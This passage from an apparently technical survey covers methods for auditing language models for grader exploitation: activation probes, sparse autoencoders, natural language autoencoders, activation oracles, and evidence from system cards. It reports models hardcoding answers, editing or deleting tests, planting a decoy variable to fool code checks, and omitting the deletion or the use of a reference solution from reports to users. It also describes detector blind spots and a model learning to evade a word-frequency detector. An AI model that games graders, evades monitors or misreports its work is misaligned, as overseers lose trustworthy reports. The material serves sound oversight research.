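| Activation probe (MultiMax) | 0.987 | 92% | 71% |
| Self-report probe on the final files | 0.993 | 91% | 78% |
| 22 simple features of the final files | 0.985 | 75% | 93% |
| Word frequencies in the final files | 0.953 | 83% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B asked whether the files take a shortcut | 0.785 | 68% | 6% |
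| Activation probes combined with the 22 features | 0.997 | 99% | 98% |

The 22 features include whether the model removed test cases and whether expected outputs appear in the solution. Measured by AUC, they perform about as well as the activation probe, and better when the tests are editable. In a smaller replication on Llama-3.1-8B, where nearly all the exploits were edits to the tests, checking only whether the test file had changed gave an AUC of 0.942, against 0.920 for the activation probe. The activations help most when they are combined with the files, and when the tests are read-only. An auditor who reports a probe's accuracy should therefore also report that of a text-based detector, so that readers can tell what access to the internals added.

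The prompt is another possible shortcut for the probe. Qwen3-8B was instructed to pass the tests "by any means necessary", and the read-only version of the prompt explicitly allowed hardcoding. Exploitative and clean episodes had the same instructions, so the wording alone could not separate them, but the probe might have relied on cheating being permitted. Jiang and colleagues removed that permission from the read-only prompt and ran the model 4,000 more times. The exploitation rate fell from 22% to 0.9% (37 episodes). With its old threshold, the activation probe detected 73% of these and flagged 0.1% of the honest episodes. This result is encouraging, but 37 cases spread over ten problems are too few for a precise estimate.

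A third possibility was that the probe may have been detecting success, because most exploits on read-only tasks passed the visible tests and most clean attempts failed them. Among passing episodes alone, the probe's AUC was still 0.993. With editable tests, only 17 problems had both honest and exploitative passes, and the probe's AUC on those was 0.906 (confidence interval 0.815 to 0.981). Simply checking whether the test file had changed gave an AUC of 0.884 on the same episodes, so the probe may be doing little more there than detecting the edit.

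A probe could succeed just by responding to words like "hardcoded", because a comment named the shortcut in 93% of the exploitative solutions to read-only tasks. To check this, the researchers took solutions written by further-trained versions of the model and ran the text through the original model. They used a closely related probe that weights tokens by learned importance instead of taking the top eight. Its AUC was still 0.98 among 2,132 solutions without such words, so it evidently responds to more than the comments.

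The same check also suggests that the probe recognises exploitative code as the model processes it, regardless of who wrote it or why. The original model's activations revealed the exploits in those solutions even though it had not written them. Two other results fit this interpretation. The most accurate single detector in the study, with an AUC of 0.998, also worked by running the finished files through the model again. The activation probe's AUC rose as the code appeared, from 0.79 after the first tenth of the final turn to 0.92 at the halfway point and 0.98 at nine tenths. Such a probe is useful for finding a stored exploit routine while it is running, but it gives much less insight into a model that has a drive to score highly and is currently writing honest code.

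More generally, Gao argues that a model computes its activations from its input text, so they add no information about what will happen beyond what the text already provides. An observer with all the text and unlimited ability could predict as well as any probe. Probes can still help because real observers have limited ability, but a probe's accuracy alone is not evidence of hidden intent.

### Expecting to do well without seeking reward

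A probe may also respond to the model's estimate of its chances. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for signals of expected success in models solving mathematics problems and other tasks. If s is the text so far and r is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value of s is

V(s) = E[r | s],

the probability that the model will end up with the right answer if it continues from there. The researchers trained a small two-layer network to predict V from the activations at one layer. They then removed most of its inputs and kept those with the largest weights. Predictions hardly got worse with under 1% of the inputs left, and the researchers call the remaining ones value neurons.

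The prediction works only moderately well before the model has written any of its answer. Across four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe on all the activations and 0.62 for question length alone. For the smallest model, question length did better than the value neurons on both benchmarks, so what looks like self-assessment may partly reflect how hard the question is.

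Xu and colleagues also set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one early layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 75% to 37%, but was 77% when they zeroed the same number of random neurons instead. On two tests of factual recall, accuracy changed by less than four percentage points. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because some of the selected neurons may also have unusually large activations, and zeroing such neurons could do damage for other reasons.

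Even if the interpretation is right, it does not show that these models seek reward. In this study, "reward" means a correct answer, which is also what the user wants. A model can estimate V(s), much as a student senses that an exam is going well, and still solve the problem honestly. Showing reward-seeking would require cases in which the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

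If most exploitative episodes in the training data pass and most clean ones fail, a probe for expected success will look like a probe for exploitation. Jiang and colleagues trained a probe to predict only whether an episode would pass the visible tests. On editable tests it did this with an AUC of 0.98, but it ranked exploit attempts below honest work, with an AUC of 0.35. Among failing episodes alone the AUC was still only 0.38, so the failure of many attempts does not by itself explain the low ranking. The training and test data should therefore include honest passes, honest failures, successful exploits and failed exploits. If a probe's score follows success across these groups, it is detecting the model's confidence that it will pass rather than exploitation.

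### Why most alarms can be false

Even a probe that detects the right thing can produce mostly false alarms if exploitation is rare. Suppose an auditor runs 100,000 episodes, of which 100 are exploitative, and the probe detects 90% of the exploitative episodes and raises a false alarm on 1% of the clean ones. It will flag 90 exploitative episodes and 999 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
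|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are right, which is about 8%. In general, if π is the share of episodes that are exploitative, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The false-alarm rate matters more here than recall. If the activation probe of Jiang and colleagues performed as it did in their tests, it would find 92 of the 100 exploits at a 1% false-alarm rate, and about 8% of its flags would be correct. With a stricter threshold, at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, it would find 79, and 44% of its flags would be correct. The stricter threshold lowers recall more on editable tests, from 71% to 41%.

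A low share of correct flags is tolerable in an audit because a few confirmed cases can show that the disposition still exists. It may therefore be worth having a person or a stronger model review 1,089 episodes to find 90. But the auditor cannot skip the review and just count the flags. A completely clean model would produce about 1,000 flags, give or take 30 or so by chance if the episodes are independent. The 89 extra flags in the example would stand out only if the false-alarm rate were known to be almost exactly 1%, and that rate can change with the prompt. When Jiang and colleagues removed "by any means necessary" from the prompt for editable tests, the same probe at the same threshold flagged 3% of honest episodes.

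Only 10 of the 98,911 unflagged episodes are exploitative, mostly because exploitation was assumed to be rare to begin with. The probe reduced the share of exploitative episodes from 1 in 1,000 overall to about 1 in 10,000 among those it didn't flag. That reduction applies only to exploits that the probe detects 90% of the time.

### What a silent probe can mean

If a probe raises no more alarms than the expected number of false ones, one possible explanation is that the model didn't exploit anything in the episodes the auditor ran. Even then, it might do so in other episodes.

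The model may also have exploited its grader in a way the probe does not recognise. Jiang and colleagues trained five versions of their probe, differing only in how they pooled the tokens. They trained them only on tasks with editable tests, where nearly all the cheating involved changing the tests. They then tried the probes on tasks with read-only tests, where the model hardcoded or special-cased the answers.

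| Pooling | AUC on editable tests | AUC on read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weighting of tokens | 0.990 | 0.671 |
| Eight highest scores (MultiMax) | 0.980 | 0.959 |
| Highest average over 32 consecutive tokens | 0.974 | 0.770 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.963 | 0.785 |
| Last token | 0.962 | 0.592 |

The version that did best on familiar exploits was second worst on unfamiliar ones. An auditor who had tested only on edited test files would have picked that version, and then taken its failure to flag hardcoding as evidence that there was none. Adding examples of hardcoding to the training data raised all five versions to at least 0.995 on read-only tasks, but auditors can do this only for exploits that somebody has already found.

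Mistakes in the labels can create the same blind spot. In their first round of labelling, Jiang and colleagues used a filter that skipped very short solutions. As a result, they counted as clean a group of episodes in which the model emptied or gutted the test file and submitted no solution. One activation detector trained on those labels learned to treat this form of cheating as a sign of honesty, and scored such episodes as less likely to be cheating than honest failures, with an AUC of 0.16.

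The threshold may also be too high. Gao studied an agent that sometimes obeyed malicious instructions planted in its tools' output, a different fault from reward hacking but one that poses the same problem for a probe. One probe had an AUC of 0.92 but, at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent acted unsafely. The unsafe episodes scored higher than most safe ones, but not higher than the few safe ones that determined the threshold. Retraining the model can also shift all the scores, so that an old threshold no longer gives the intended false-alarm rate. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports one model update in which the rate rose from 1% to 15% while the AUC barely changed.

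To tell these explanations apart, the auditor should look at the probe's scores as well as its alarms, and should include known exploits of several kinds. If the known exploits score above clean episodes but below the threshold, the threshold is too high, and the auditor can lower it and accept having more episodes to review. If one kind of exploit scores no higher than clean work, the probe cannot detect that kind at any threshold. If the probe detects every known kind and still finds nothing in the corrected model's own episodes, the remaining doubt concerns exploits that nobody has thought of and situations that the auditor did not create.

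The auditor also needs to know how the developers corrected the model. Jiang and colleagues used several detectors as penalties in reinforcement learning, lowering the model's reward when its code looked exploitative. When the penalty came from the word-frequency detector, the model learned to leave out the telltale comments. The detector's AUC on the model's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14, and it scored 339 of 344 exploits below 0.5. An activation probe not used in the training flagged 96% of the same exploits. Activation probes used as penalties stayed much more reliable than the word-frequency detector, at least over the 360 training steps tested. Even so, if a detector helped to correct the model, its failure to flag exploits is weaker evidence that the drive is gone than the same result from a detector kept out of training.

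## Searching features and activation descriptions for grader reasoning

A probe can find only exploitation that resembles its labelled examples. An auditor who has no examples, or who worries about exploits nobody has thought of, can run a more open-ended search of the activations. One method splits each activation into a few parts that the auditor can label. Another uses a language model to describe the activation in words. Both produce hypotheses about what the audited model represents, which the auditor then has to check.

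### Splitting an activation into features

An activation in a model such as Llama-3.1-8B is a list of about 4,000 numbers. A model can represent more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list, and letting the directions overlap. A single number therefore rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the overlap by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the standard form, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, an encoder turns the activation h into a code c with one number for each feature:

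c = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

ĥ = W_dec c + b_dec = b_dec + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …

Here d₁ is the direction of the first feature and c₁ is how active that feature is. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise, over a large number of activations,

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes most of the code to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Developers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions.

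This training needs no labeled data. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used the method to extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet.

### From a ranking to a tested hypothesis

The auditor runs the corrected model on varied prompts, including graded tasks with a weakness to discover, and records the active features at each token. A dictionary can hold 16,000 features, too many to read, so the auditor ranks them. Ranking them by how much more active they are on graded tasks than on ungraded ones is more useful than ranking by activity alone, which mostly brings up features that are active everywhere. If a reference model is available, such as a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, the auditor can also rank features by how much their activity on the same texts differs between the two models.

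For each of the top features, the auditor reads the passages that activate it most and writes down a hypothesis about what they have in common. The auditor then tests the hypothesis on new prompts, because some features may have been selected by chance. If the auditor compared 16,384 features on two sets of prompts and kept every one that passed a test with a 5% false-positive rate, about 819 would pass even if no feature really differed between the sets.

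A feature can also rank highly because it responds to something that merely accompanies grading. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares reasoning that scored well with reasoning that scored badly, and the high-scoring reasoning was longer. A feature that separates the two groups might therefore respond to length, or to whether the solution is finished.

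Suppose the search finds a feature whose top three passages are an instruction saying that a script will score the answer, a line from an exam paper, and a block of test code. The auditor labels it "this will be graded", but a feature for exams or for code tests might have similar top passages. The auditor can distinguish between these explanations by using new prompts for which each one predicts a different pattern of activation.

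| What the model is doing | If the feature means "my output will be graded" | If it means "school or exams" | If it means "code tests" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to a customer, when a reward model will score the letter | Active | Silent | Silent |
| Writing a function that a hidden test script will score | Active | Silent | Active |
| Explaining to a programmer how unit tests work | Silent | Silent | Active |
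| Describing the history of a village school | Silent | Active | Silent |
| Marking a pupil's exam essay | Silent | Active | Silent |

The last row also tests a fourth explanation, that the feature responds to grading in general, in which case it would be active when the model grades someone else's work. The auditor should use many prompts for each row and compare average activations, since real features are rarely completely inactive.

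Auditors also need to test whether a feature tracks the presence of a grader or only the vocabulary of grading. "Nobody will score this answer" uses that vocabulary but involves no grader, while "only entries above 0.8 go through to the next round" implies a grader without mentioning one. A feature that responds only to the first sentence is tracking words. A feature that is active only while the model reads the instruction may just reflect the text. If it stays active while the model chooses how to write the function, it is more likely to influence that choice, although only altering the feature can show that it does.

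A feature that passes all these tests still represents only a grader, and any capable model can be expected to have such features. To find reasoning about exploitation, the auditor would look for features that activate when the grader's checks have a gap but not when the same grader's checks have none.

### Describing an activation in words

Reading thousands of passages to label features is slow, and a feature's label is often broad. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the dictionary of features with ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a short description. The reconstructor then produces an estimate ĥ of the activation from the description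 alone. As in an SAE, training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

Untrained copies produce nonsense, because a language model has never had to read its own middle-layer activations as input. The researchers therefore started with supervised training. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. They trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Reinforcement learning followed, with a higher reward for descriptions that led to a better reconstruction. They measured progress by the fraction of variance explained,

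FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the supervised stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

The reconstructor grades the verbaliser, which could in principle exploit it by hiding a code in the text. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information. The researchers also tested whether the descriptions relate to the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The rhyme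 changed as intended about half the time. Anthropic has since used NLAs to look for unspoken awareness of tests and graders in Claude models.

The descriptions also contain made-up claims. One named a particular Korean chronicle when the text discussed Korean historical records without mentioning that chronicle. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about its details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the effect was too noisy to use for verifying any single claim.

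Studies disagree somewhat about how often the descriptions make false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the source text. The text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. The two teams used different models and judging procedures, which may explain the disagreement.

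The descriptions were still informative. Given only a description, a second language model picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In one example, the source text gave a singer's stage name and real name, and the description correctly identified the topic as a person's real name but gave several wrong names. An auditor should therefore give some weight to recurring themes but very little to names, numbers or quotations.

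Both teams could check only claims about the text. The text may neither support nor contradict a description's claim that the model is preparing to mislead a grader, and Lek and colleagues' measure would presumably count such a claim as unsupported even if it were correct. An auditor can test such a claim indirectly by running the NLA on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a grader is present or has a weakness. If graders come up equally often in the descriptions for both versions of the prompts, the auditor learns nothing about that difference from the descriptions.

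### Asking questions about an activation

An NLA describes whatever helps the reconstruction, which may not include the grader. An activation oracle answers a question that the auditor chooses. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built one by training an adapter for a copy of the target model. The prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the target model to the oracle's own activation h, rescaled to the same length:

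h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, it answered questions about instructions that a model had received, such as what tone they called for. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones that produced the activations. Every example has a known answer, but none concerns a hidden objective, so an auditor has to assume that the skill carries over to finding one.

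Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that followed hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. Each test model had one narrow, artificial secret, and the researchers warn that ordinary training changes a model in richer ways.

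An oracle's correct answer may still reveal little about the model's reasoning. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text alone. If the prompt mentions a test script, an oracle that reports thoughts about tests may have recovered only the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues addressed this by training models on facts about fictional people and then giving them only a person's name. Their oracles for open models got about 14% of the facts right, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy, so the oracles recovered some information that was not in the text.

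Oracles also invent answers, since nothing in their training rewards admitting uncertainty and the question suggests what to say. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLAs into oracles, simple rewording of the questions shifted the scores by about ten percentage points in either direction. The auditor can reduce some of these errors. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asking again with the two words swapped and averaging the results. Suppose the oracle favours "evaluation" by 1.5 when that word comes last and "deployment" by 0.5 when "deployment" comes last. Averaging cancels the tendency to pick the last word and leaves a preference of 0.5 for "evaluation".

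The auditor can also ask the oracle the same question several times and keep only the answers that agree, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) describes. This removes random guesses but not mistakes that the oracle makes every time.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on the model under audit can make it less accurate. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word, then compared oracles trained on different models. For the versions trained only on this task, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B recovered the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a version with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a version with the same secret. Simple classifiers could still recover the word from activations inside the failing oracles,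 so the information was present in the oracles but missing from their answers.

The differences were smaller for versions trained to refuse all questions about the secret, and a single word that is always present is a much simpler target than a drive to exploit graders. Still, if an oracle trained on the corrected model doesn't mention graders, the auditor should repeat the question with an oracle trained on an earlier checkpoint.

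### Reconstructing the reward a model seems to pursue

Instead of reading the model's activations, an auditor can work backwards from its behaviour to a reward that would explain it, and then search that reward for suspicious features. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, did this with a pair of models, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. They assume that training made a response y to a prompt x more likely in proportion to the exponential of its reward, which gives

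R(x, y) = ln(P_after(y | x) / P_before(y | x)) + ln Z(x),

where Z(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt. If training made one response eight times as likely and left another unchanged, the first has a reward higher by ln 8, or about 2.1.

Computing Z(x) would require adding up all possible responses, so the researchers trained a separate network to estimate R through a guessing task. For each prompt, the network scores one response from the later model and four from the earlier one. The probability it assigns to response i being the later model's is

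exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(R₀) + … + exp(R₄)),

and Z(x) cancels out. If the later model's response scores 2 and the other four score 0, this probability is 65%. Training raises it by adjusting the scores. The researchers tested the network on Llama-2-7B models trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and the true rewards was 0.81 to 0.89.

Next, they trained an SAE on the layer just before the network's final score. The score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so each feature makes its own contribution to the reward, equal to its activity times a fixed weight. The researchers then took examples of reward hacking and calculated, for each feature,

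H = (average contribution on hacked examples − usual average) / usual standard deviation.

If a feature usually adds 0.2 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and adds 0.5 on hacked examples, H is 3. They flagged features that had H above 2 and raised the reward on hacked examples, then used the combined contribution of these features to detect hacking. The table gives this detector's AUC on three kinds of hacking, alongside the AUC of the exploited reward model's own score and of a simple rule for each kind.

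| Kind of reward hacking | IR³ | Score from the exploited reward model | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimising an artificial stand-in for a known true reward | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Padding answers to make them longer | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The abstract also claims a precision above 90%, but none of the results tables reports that figure.

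These results depend on a set of about 100 to 500 known hacked examples, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method against unanticipated hacking. None of the three kinds of hacking involves cheating on software tests. The method is also less informative about a corrected model, because its SAE reads the reconstructed reward network, not the model under audit, and that network learned only from the text of responses. If the corrected model no longer special-cases on the sampled prompts, the network has no evidence from which to learn a reward for special-casing. Many different rewards can also explain the same behaviour. The method is therefore better suited to the checkpoint from before the correction, where it could show which habits the original training had rewarded and give the auditor features to look for in the corrected model.

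### What the search can miss

An SAE can't reveal a concept that its dictionary lacks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on invented documents about biases in reward models and had learned to exploit those biases secretly. An SAE trained on general text had features for individual biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that reward models have biases. An auditor using this SAE would have seen the odd habits but not the motive that connects them. They cite earlier work by Bricken and colleagues in which automated auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the test model's own data and failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents.

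An NLA trained on general text did mention reward models in this case. It was initialized from the test model, so it already had some knowledge of the documents. This NLA read activations from just before the middle of the model. NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the biases but never the reward models, so an auditor who used only that layer would have missed the concept.

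A concept may also be present but spread over many features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature splitting into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation as a whole. Larger dictionaries often make this worse. The concept "this will be graded" could similarly split into features for test scripts, rubrics and leaderboards, each too weak to rank highly.

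A related problem is absorption, which *Tree SAE* (2026) describes as a general feature failing to activate in some cases where more specific features activate instead. A general grader feature might then be inactive whenever a feature for test scripts is active, which is where an auditor of a coding model would look. *C²R* (2026) traces both problems to a sparsity penalty that treats each activation separately, so nothing makes the SAE represent a concept the same way in different texts. An auditor can partly compensate by ranking related features as groups.

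An SAE can have these problems even when it reconstructs activations well, so an auditor cannot use low reconstruction error as evidence that the features are the right ones. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 SAE training runs on artificial data generated from a known dictionary. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet no SAE recovered the whole dictionary, and only a small share of the true features had a match. The result does not give a failure rate for real audits, because artificial data may be harder or easier than a language model's activations.

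The reconstruction leaves out some of the activation, partly because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose a concept adds an amount a along a direction that it shares with no other feature. If the SAE reconstructs an amount c, its loss for that direction is (a − c)² + λc, which is lowest at c = a − λ/2, or at c = 0 if a is below λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the best possible SAE of this type would leave out a grader signal of strength 0.04. To check for missing information, the auditor can train a probe on the residual h − ĥ. If the probe separates graded prompts from ungraded ones, the SAE has lost some information that distinguishes them.

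For NLAs, an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 means that 20% to 40% of the variance is missing. FVE doesn't measure what is missing, and a signal that accounts for 1% of the variance could disappear while lowering FVE by only 0.01. Lek and colleagues also show that training may not reward a description for including certain information. For example, an activation of length 1 might be equally likely to point north, south, east or west. With no description, the reconstructor's best guess has an average squared error of 2. A description that narrows the options to north and south is informative, but a guess of "north" then has an error of 0 or 4 with equal probability, so the average is still 2. Lek and colleagues propose a different training signal that rewards such descriptions, and in their tests it also slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

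An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The auditor has to sample tokens, and can also miss a brief thought about the grader that falls between the samples. In one of Anthropic's tests, awareness of being tested showed up less often in descriptions of 50 random tokens per response than in the model's own written text.

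Finally, the label on a feature may be wrong. Beigi and colleagues had GPT-4o label each flagged feature from the hundred passages that activated it most, but they took those passages only from the hacked examples, so a feature for polite hedging in any context would get a label that suggests hacking. A label can also be too broad, which is more dangerous when an audit finds nothing. If the feature labelled "this will be graded" actually responds to exam vocabulary, it will stay inactive on coding tasks even when the model is reasoning about its tests. Before treating a feature's inactivity as evidence, the auditor has to show that it becomes active on prompts of the same kind where a grader is plainly present.

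## Measuring grader awareness in production models and testing its effects

In four system cards published between April and July 2026, Anthropic reports using these methods on models it was about to release. It looked for grader awareness, meaning reasoning about being graded that appears in a model's text or only in its activations. The results show what the methods find in models trained for real use, where nobody has planted a flaw. None of the models was a known reward hacker that Anthropic had caught and corrected, so the results cannot be used to judge whether a correction worked.

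### Two transcripts and a first estimate

The April card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes using SAE features to search training transcripts. Anthropic listed concepts in advance, including reward hacking and deception, and found features for them by comparing prompts that involve a concept with similar prompts that do not. It then sampled transcripts during training and flagged any in which a feature's highest activation fell in the top 1% of a calibration set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. Researchers read the most worrying of the rest.

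This procedure finds examples but cannot measure how common they are, because about one transcript in a hundred will exceed the threshold for any feature even if nothing is wrong. In one flagged transcript, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" became active while the model searched its file system for anything about how its work would be scored, and the model eventually found the grading criteria.

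No feature represented the grader itself. Evidence of unspoken reasoning about graders came instead from an NLA's descriptions of the activations. In the first of two cases Anthropic presents, the model had to complete a task without macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable called No_macro_used to true. The script never used that variable. One description of the activations at that point was "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", although the model had written nothing about a check.

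In the second case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying it. Its final report did not mention the deletion. About 10% of the descriptions referred to a grader, including a worry about being penalised for deleting tests.

The first case is better evidence that the model was trying to influence a grader, because a variable that does nothing is hard to explain unless someone or something is meant to read it. In the second case, the model was told in its prompt that most of its reward came from making the failing tests pass, so some awareness of grading is unsurprising. Anthropic did not test whether the reasoning caused the behaviour in either case.

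In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gave the first estimate of how common such reasoning is. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across the model's reinforcement learning. In each episode, it picked 50 random tokens from the model's own turns and used an NLA to describe their activations. A Claude-based classifier judged whether each description showed reasoning about a grader. For episodes with such descriptions, a second classifier judged whether the model was adapting its behaviour to game the grader instead of pursuing the intended objective.

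In about 5% of episodes, the model was aware of being graded, though the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not say so. The second classifier found exploitative awareness in 0.5% of episodes. That figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, so dividing it by the 5% does not give the share of unspoken awareness that was exploitative. Both figures are averages over training and may not describe the finished model. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and does not trust the method to give precise rates.

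A simple calculation shows why the rates are uncertain in both directions. If a model reasons about its grader at a share q of an episode's tokens, the chance that 50 random tokens include at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − q)^50.

This is 99% for q = 10%, as in the transcript with the deleted test, but 39% for q = 1% and 5% for q = 0.1%. The sample will usually catch sustained reasoning about a grader and usually miss a single brief thought. The same formula applies to false positives. If the NLA and classifier together falsely report reasoning about a grader at one token in a thousand, and one report is enough to count an episode as grader-aware, about 5% of episodes would be counted even if none were grader-aware. Anthropic says that other early experiments gave it some confidence that the NLA's reports of awareness were not simply made up. But an auditor who reports such a rate should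 also report the rate the same procedure gives on text where the model has no reason to think of a grader.

### Nominal and exploitative awareness

The most detailed study is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June. The two are the same underlying model, released with different safeguards, but the study used another version. That version differs from the final Mythos 5 in ways that Anthropic says could significantly change the results. Anthropic did not change the training in direct response to concerns about grader awareness.

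The June study distinguishes nominal awareness, in which the model only registers that a grader exists, from exploitative awareness, in which the model considers how the grader will interpret what it does. For example, "a script will run these tests" would be nominal, while "the grader reads only the summary, so the summary should stress that I followed every instruction" would be exploitative. Most of the awareness Anthropic found was nominal, and almost none of it appeared in the model's text.

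The line between the two is hard to draw. A programmer who adds comments because the reviewer will look for them is considering how someone will interpret the work, but few people would call that cheating. In May, Anthropic had defined exploitative awareness more narrowly, as behaviour adapted to game the grader. The models and tasks also differed, but the change in definition alone means an auditor can't compare the May and June rates directly.

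One episode shows what activations can add to the text a model writes. A coding agent was working in a repository whose version history contained the reference solution, and the task did not forbid looking at it. In its written reasoning, the model acknowledged that the task was graded and decided to use the reference. Its report to the user did not mention this. The written reasoning already revealed the exploit, but in it the model justified one choice as ordinary engineering. At that point, the NLA described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and "not just 'matching the grader'". The researchers found the transcript by luck, because a probe for boredom had flagged it.

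To measure how often this happens, Anthropic first divided its coding environments into two groups according to the risk that a model would exploit a language-model grader. It again sampled 50 tokens per episode and had an NLA describe them. This time, it sent any descriptions that mentioned a grader to a second classifier, along with the nearby text and a summary of the environment and episode. That classifier decided whether the awareness was real and unspoken, and whether it was nominal or exploitative. The extra context should remove some false alarms, such as a description that mentions grading because the task is to write a grading program.

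Both kinds of awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost exclusively there. This is some evidence that the measurement detects something real, because an NLA that invented graders at random would do so about equally often in both groups. But the groups also differ in their prompts and objectives, so the NLA could be responding to those differences.

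Anthropic therefore checked the NLA with a simple kind of probe that needs no labelled episodes. It took the model's activation at the end of the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and subtracted it from the activation at the end of a longer version, such as one saying that the assistant is in a training episode and will be graded on its style. The difference, v, is a direction associated with being graded. If h is the activation at a sampled token and h̄ is the average over all the activations collected, the token's score is

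(h − h̄)·v / (‖h − h̄‖ ‖v‖).

The score is 1 if the activation differs from the average in exactly the direction v, 0 if the direction is unrelated to v, and −1 if it is opposite to v. Anthropic repeated this with five longer phrases, ranging from one that mentions only a training episode to one in which the assistant exploits a language model judge.

Scores were higher in the high-risk environments and, within those environments, higher for the transcripts in which the NLA had found grader awareness. The second result is more useful because a difference between the two groups of environments can't explain it, but it doesn't show that the two methods agree about individual transcripts. Anthropic compared NLAs and probes as measures of a related concept, the model's awareness of being tested, and found a small positive correlation. The NLA could separate many test scenarios from real use where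 the probes could not. Anthropic is unsure whether the methods measure different aspects of awareness or are just noisy.

Anthropic could not measure grader awareness with SAEs in June, and had found no grader feature in the April transcripts either. It suggests that its dictionaries may lack the feature, or that its way of interpreting features may be inadequate, perhaps because "my grader will read this in a certain way" combines several ideas. An auditor who had used only these SAEs would have reported no grader awareness in a model where two other methods found it.

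### The rise during training and the fall in deployment

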